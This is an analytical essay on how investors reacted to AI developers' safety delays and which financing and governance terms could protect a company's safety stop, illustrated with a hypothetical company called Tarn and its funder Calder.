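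Some market commentators thought the safety measures had increased trust in the company. That may be part of the explanation, but investors had several other reasons to buy.

The shares were already recovering before the announcement. They had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). At the last close before the announcement, they were at $91.88, more than 10% above their low. Investors looking for a bargain may simply have kept buying afterward.

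Reuters also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Shares in security companies jumped the same day, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks 10.1%. Investors could have taken the discovery as a sign of how capable Anthropic's models were. Nolan reports that rumours of an encryption breakthrough had circulated over the weekend, though some experts thought the claims were exaggerated.

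Other technology shares rose too. The Nasdaq index gained 1.45% and Alphabet, Google's parent, gained 7.4%. Economists use an *event study* to separate a company's news from a general rise in the market. They estimate how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and subtract the part of the day's return that the market explains. If Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq, the unexplained part would be:

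15.9% − (2 × 1.45%) = 13.0%

The market therefore explains little of the rise, but the other 13 points could have come from the delay, the encryption news or the recovery from the previous week. The multiple of two is also only an assumption, because event studies usually rely on months of prices and Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement.

The falling market makes the rise even harder to interpret. The Nasdaq lost 3.8% over November, and both it and the S&P 500 had their worst November since 2008. Prices often swing sharply in such a market, and a share that has fallen far can rebound on small news. 정 attributes the falls partly to doubts about whether AI investment would pay off. An investor with those doubts who did not care about safety might still have welcomed a delay as a sign that Anthropic would spend more cautiously.

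Share prices also respond to how news compares with what investors expected. Investors who had feared a six-month pause might have bought shares when they learned it would be six weeks, even though they would have preferred no delay.

The rise in price does not by itself show that investors welcomed the delay, because Amodei's essay contained many other proposals. For example, he proposed that the government have the power to block releases and training runs that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. By the same reasoning, the rise would show that investors welcomed this power too, yet some of them had objected strongly when the government intervened in June.

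OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so there is no comparable share price to show how investors reacted to its delays. The company had difficulty closing a $20 billion funding round in early December. Investors' dislike of the delays may have contributed, but slow revenue growth explains the difficulty at least as well.

### Investors' complaints about government delays

In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during this limited release, according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. About two weeks earlier, a government directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that customers were already using.

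Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the government's involvement "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. He expected "re-rating pressure", meaning investors would value AI companies less highly if the government could delay their best products. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

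Both investors objected to delays whose length and conditions the companies could not control. Neither argued that dangerous models should go on sale. A company that imposes its own delay knows what it has to fix and can end the delay once it has done so. It can also choose a convenient time, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 soon after launching three other models. The directive to Anthropic was more disruptive because it interrupted existing sales.

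This makes it plausible that investors tolerate voluntary delays better than government ones. But the evidence is only a few comments in June and one day's trading in November, and no investor is known to have compared the two kinds of delay. Investors might complain just as much about a voluntary delay if it took a popular model off the market.

### How hard a test the delays were

These cases show that well-funded companies can choose to delay training and releases, but not what would happen if a funder seriously objected.

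No funder is on record as opposing any of the six delays. The complaints in June suggest that at least some investors would have spoken to the press if they had been angry, though a large shareholder or cloud partner could more easily have called the chief executive privately. At Anthropic, even an investor who objected would have had little formal power, because the trust and the founders choose the directors between them.

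None of the delays is known to have triggered a contractual penalty either. OpenAI's delays ended long before Amazon's 2028 deadline for making the rest of its investment, and six weeks of lost sales would have a limited effect on the twelve-month revenue targets in Google's agreement with Anthropic.

The chief executives also supported the delays, at least in public. Altman called for the industry to slow down, and Amodei announced Anthropic's measures himself. No one is known to have imposed any of the six delays on an unwilling chief executive, so they are weak evidence of whether a committee or board could block a release that management wanted. The government imposed a delay on Anthropic in June, but a government directive does not depend on the company's own safety stop, and a funder could not lift it by replacing directors.

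The six-week training delay may also have set Anthropic back less than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay, and Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can still make much of the same progress.

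Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Amodei's claim is about Anthropic's position relative to its competitors and Lifland's estimate is about when AI becomes dangerous. But if the delay hardly postpones dangerous abilities, it may hardly postpone valuable ones either, and investors would have little reason to oppose it.

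Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop the next. The AI Futures Project expects this wait to have a larger effect. It estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would come a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

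Anthropic's pause on general releases could become a harder test because it has no fixed end date and applies to models the company could otherwise sell. If improving the filters took six months and OpenAI released a better model in the meantime, Anthropic could lose customers and fall short of the revenue that part of Google's money depends on.

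## Financing terms that protect or weaken a safety stop

Google can defer part of its promised money if Anthropic misses a revenue target because it paused new releases. The two companies could have agreed in advance that a safety stop would suspend the target. Such a term can protect a stop from a funder, although another clause in the same agreement may undo the protection.

Published proposals cover some of these terms. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises boards to decide who can pause a release, how the company would pay for the delay, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, included promises about the company's finances and its partners' contracts.

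The sample wordings in the table are illustrative. They imagine a negotiation between Tarn, the invented AI company, and its funders, including Calder.

| Protective term | Sample wording | Route it blocks | Term that undoes it | Known example or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch only after safety approval | "Tarn shall launch by 30 June if its safety committee has approved the launch in writing." | Direct order | A promise to remove any internal obstacle to the launch | Example: OpenAI's committee, under a contract with the foundation. Proposal: Williams and Freund, for Anthropic's board |
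| Deadline extension clause | "A safety stop moves every earlier deadline in this agreement to 30 days after the stop ends." | Financial penalty | A final date that no event can move | No known AI example |
| No default | "A safety stop is not a default, and neither is a missed revenue or cash covenant that it causes." | Financial penalty | A clause that treats a default on any other loan as a default on this one | No known AI example |
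| Limit on removal | "Until 90 days after a safety stop ends, Calder shall not vote to remove anyone who ordered it, except for serious misconduct." | Replacement | A shareholder override, which Fried and Reiter defend | Examples: OpenAI's Class N shares, Anthropic's trust |
| Bar on a partner's release | "The partner shall not offer a model to customers while Tarn's safety stop on it is in force." | Partner's copy | A licence to sell every model from the day training ends | Related example: Anthropic's 2023 policy |
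| Outside enforcement | "California's attorney general may enforce these terms, and Tarn shall give 21 days' notice before waiving them." | Any route that opens when the parties drop a protection | A clause that lets only the parties enforce the agreement | Example: OpenAI's agreement with California |
| Survival | "These terms bind any buyer of Tarn or its models and continue after a public offering." | Replacement | Automatic termination on a sale or listing | Example: Anthropic's trust. Proposal: Not For Private Gain, for OpenAI |
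| Cash reserve | "Tarn shall keep enough cash to pay its costs for 180 days without revenue from a new model." | Financial penalty and informal pressure | A loan covenant that forbids Tarn to spend the reserve | Example: Anthropic's 2023 policy. Proposal: Sharma |

### Approval before launch

If Tarn's duty to launch begins only when its committee approves, Tarn does not break its promise by waiting, and until then there is no duty for a judge to enforce. Calder could weaken this protection by adding that the committee may not "unreasonably withhold" approval, a common phrase in commercial contracts. A judge would then decide whether the committee had been reasonable.

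The committee might still approve anything management wants. The parties could refer to the developer's published safety framework instead, but many frameworks would give a judge little to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they had a policy of halting development until their safeguards were good enough. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less.

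A developer can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led that rewrite, points out that the company had always been free to revise its policy. A contract can limit this by applying the framework as it stood at signing, plus any later changes that make it stricter. Sharma would also require a record, made before the release, of who overrode a stop and why.

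### Deadlines and defaults

The wording of a deadline extension clause determines how much time Tarn gains. Its safety stop lasts 184 days, from 1 March to 1 September. If the clause added a day for each day of the stop, the 30 June deadline would move to 31 December, four months after the engineers finished. Under the wording in the table, it would move to 1 October. Calder would prefer the table's wording because it gives Tarn less time to fix problems unrelated to safety.

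Funders rarely keep money available indefinitely, so they usually want a final date. Amazon's obligation to OpenAI, for example, ends on 31 December 2028. A final date several years away does little harm. But if Tarn's were 31 August, the clause would fail one day before the model was ready, and the committee would face the most pressure in the week before that date.

A later launch date also does not change a target for revenue over the past twelve months, like the one in Google's agreement. The parties would have to lower the target or exclude the months of the stop from the calculation. No AI financing agreement is publicly known to do this, but the companies have redacted so many terms that one might.

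Loan agreements need separate wording, because a delay can breach a covenant that does not mention a launch. A lender might excuse a missed revenue covenant if Tarn was still paying interest. It would be much less likely to excuse missed payments, and the sample wording does not require that. Tarn would also need the same term in all its loans. If only one of its two lenders accepted the term, the other could declare a default, which might then count as a default under the first lender's agreement too.

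### Protecting the people who ordered the stop

Calder can promise not to vote to remove a committee member, but that promise does not bind Tarn's other shareholders. Tarn's charter could offer stronger protection by giving a separate class of shares the sole right to elect certain directors. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this method. Even then, a hostile board might appoint enough new committee members to outvote the existing ones, or take away the committee's staff. Members could also resign under pressure, as most of OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

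Anthropic limits its trust's power to remove one of the directors the trust elects. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the removal of this designated director if it is without cause, and Anthropic's employees then vote on the question. The rule could keep a cautious director on the board if the trustees gave in to a funder, but it could also keep one who had ignored a danger.

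Founder control protects a safety stop only if the founder supports it. Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, reportedly gave her enough votes to decide any board matter. According to Fortune (2025), the founding team's shares were to carry 100 times the votes of standard shares. These terms would prevent investors from replacing Murati to lift a stop she supported, but they would also let her overrule directors who wanted to impose one.

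### Keeping a partner from releasing the model

Anthropic's 2023 policy required its contracts with distribution partners to hold them to the same safety measures as Anthropic, or similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.4* (2026) requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This review requirement doesn't specify terms that a contract must include, so it depends more on the officer's judgment.

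A promise is weak protection if the partner already has usable weights, so Tarn should keep the decryption key until the committee approves the launch. The clause should also cover models that the partner builds from Tarn's. Otherwise, the partner could retrain the stopped model slightly and argue that it was selling a different one.

### Enforcement by outsiders and survival after a sale

Tarn and Calder can agree at any time to drop a protection they both find inconvenient. An outside enforcer makes this harder if it learns of the change and is willing to sue. California's attorney general has this role at OpenAI.

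Anthropic, the trustees and the founders' company can enforce the trust agreement. Sharma found that outside shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's market value on 30 November, that stake would cost tens of billions of dollars, whereas $2 million in shares is enough to sue over the directors' balancing duty.

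A public offering can end investors' rights as well as safety protections. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required either the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of the board to approve certain matters listed in a secret agreement. Since the listing, the founders can fill that director's seat. A term that ended every special right at listing would also have removed the trust's seats.

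A sale of the company's property is harder to control. Tarn's contracts would still bind the company if someone bought all its shares, but they would not bind a buyer of only the model's weights unless that buyer agreed to them. Tarn could promise to sell the weights only to a buyer that accepts the same terms. That promise might fail if Tarn went bankrupt, because American bankruptcy law lets a company abandon many burdensome contracts, and Tarn's creditors would want the highest price for the weights.

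### What investors have already promised

Investors' best-known voluntary commitments on AI safety are much more general than these clauses. In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a coalition of technology founders and investors, published commitments for start-ups and their funders. Axios (2023) reported that 35 investors signed, including General Catalyst and Bain Capital, with support from the US commerce secretary.

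According to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, the commitments encourage good governance, transparency, forecasts of risks and benefits, safety testing and regular improvement. An investor could support all of these and still withhold a tranche of funding if a bad test result delayed a launch.

Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* calls for "vigorous monitoring" throughout an investment and describes a duty to seek the highest possible return while keeping technology away from adversaries and criminals. An investor who accepted both would still have to decide how much return to give up for a safety delay.

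A shared standard could spare each start-up from negotiating protective terms alone. Project Liberty's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* describes consultations at a summit whose participants represented more than $4 trillion in capital. Investors with that much capital between them could make a deadline extension clause normal by putting it in their standard agreements.

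Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) describes AI financing rounds in which founders obtain the right to sell some of their own shares early. Founders with that much bargaining power could already ask for more time after a failed safety test, and an investor who expects the delay to be short would lose little by agreeing.

### Whether managers could use safety to hide a commercial failure

Investors have a good reason to resist these terms, because a manager about to miss a sales target could claim that the model is dangerous and use the safety clause to keep the money.

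Suppose Calder's $2 billion tranche requires Tarn to launch its new model by 30 June and to earn $6 billion in the twelve months to that date. The committee rightly stops the launch because the model helps beginners attack water treatment plants. But Tarn's older products are selling badly, and it earns only $4.6 billion. By Tarn's own forecast, the new model would have added $400 million between 1 April and 30 June, so without the stop Tarn would have earned $5 billion and still missed the target by $1 billion.

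Because the deadline extension clause in the table moves "every" deadline, it would also give Tarn more time to meet the revenue target. Tarn would have lost the $2 billion on 30 June if the model had been safe, so the clause makes Tarn better off with a dangerous model.

Managers who invented a danger would risk a fraud claim from Calder and, under SB 53, a penalty for false statements about catastrophic risk. But because safety thresholds require judgment, managers might not need to lie. They could stop arguing with their most worried tester. Holden Karnofsky recalled pressure at Anthropic to find that models were not dangerous, and a badly written clause could create pressure to find that they are.

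The danger of misuse also depends on who can order the stop. OpenAI's safety committee excludes the chief executive. Sharma reports that at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether risk assessments and deployment plans are adequate. An investor might therefore accept a clause that only an independent committee can trigger, but refuse one that managers can trigger.

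#### Certification by an independent evaluator

Calder could demand that an outside evaluator confirm the danger. Anthropic's current policy offers a model for choosing the evaluator. Its external reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. The trust approves the choice, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for external review and treats it as an experiment.

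If Tarn's evaluator started on 1 March and took 30 days, Calder would have an answer by 31 March, three months before the deadline. The stop should take effect before the evaluator finishes, because Tarn could otherwise release the model during testing. If the evaluator disagreed with the committee, Tarn could still withhold the model but would lose the extension. The certificate would therefore determine who paid for the delay, but not whether the model went on sale.

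An evaluator can detect a danger that managers have invented. In this case the danger would be real, so the evaluator would correctly certify it without revealing that Tarn's managers were using it as an excuse for weak sales. Calder would also need an accountant to estimate how much revenue the stop had cost. Tarn should give the accountant its sales forecast before the safety tests begin, because its managers could later exaggerate what the model would have earned.

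#### A time limit with renewal

The extension could instead last 90 days, and Tarn could renew it only with evidence that the danger remained and the repairs were progressing. The first period would end on 30 May and the second on 28 August, so Tarn would need a third for the last four days of repairs.

A limit stops managers from postponing a revenue target indefinitely, but Calder still cannot tell from it why Tarn missed the target. Tarn could honestly justify both renewals because the model would still be dangerous, but it would also gain months to improve its sales. If renewal required Calder's consent, Calder could threaten to refuse unless the committee accepted a less demanding test. An independent evaluator should therefore decide on renewals.

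The parties also have to choose the limit before they know how long a repair will take. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which a regulator must choose a rule for slowing AI development before it knows how productive safety research will be. Using estimates from the AI Futures Project, it calculates that the leading country could delay for about a year before its closest rival caught up. A single company usually has a much shorter lead, so competition might push the parties toward a limit of a few months even when repairs take longer.

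#### Partial payment during the delay

Calder could pay Tarn's computing bill of $150 million a month during the stop and deduct the payments from the tranche. Over six months it would pay $900 million, leaving $1.1 billion due at launch. Certification and time limits bring in no money during a stop, so this arrangement would help an honest company most.

It would also reward Tarn for its commercial failure, since Tarn would receive $900 million with the dangerous model but nothing with a safe one, which would have missed the revenue target. Calder could reduce this incentive by treating the payments as a loan that Tarn would have to repay if the accountant found that it would have missed the target anyway. The committee would get time to finish the repairs, but Tarn would end the stop owing $900 million.

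#### Separating the two failures

Under a narrower clause, the safety stop would move the launch deadline to 1 October, and the accountant would judge the revenue target as if the model had launched on time. Adding the missing $400 million to Tarn's revenue gives $5 billion, so Tarn would lose the tranche because of its weak sales. If Tarn had earned $5.7 billion, the same adjustment would bring its revenue to $6.1 billion, and it would keep its claim to the tranche.

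This removes most of the reward for a false safety claim. Managers could still inflate the forecast, but they would have to do it before they knew the test results, and Calder could use the higher forecast to demand a higher target. Even with the clause, if sales were poor, the committee would have to keep holding the model back at a company that had just lost $2 billion.

### Cash for a long delay

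At that point Tarn needs cash already in reserve. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training or a long delay before deployment. The governance commitments in the July 2026 version do not include that promise.

Sharma suggests that boards, before approving a launch, ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The model would show which computing bills continued, what the company owed its customers, and what happened to its cash, financial forecasts and staff pay. He calls the 90 days a stress test, not a standard for every company.

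Anthropic would pass a simple version of this test, because three months of its computing commitments would use only about 7% of its cash even if it earned nothing. This estimate leaves out wages and other costs, but Anthropic could also keep selling its existing models.

A reserve helps only if the company is free to spend it. Holm, the company in the earlier example, had $3 billion in cash, enough for its 60 days of repairs. If a loan covenant required it to keep at least $1 billion, Holm could spend only $2 billion, which would last 50 days at $40 million a day. It would then have to find new money, persuade the lender to waive the covenant, or release the model ten days before the repairs were finished.
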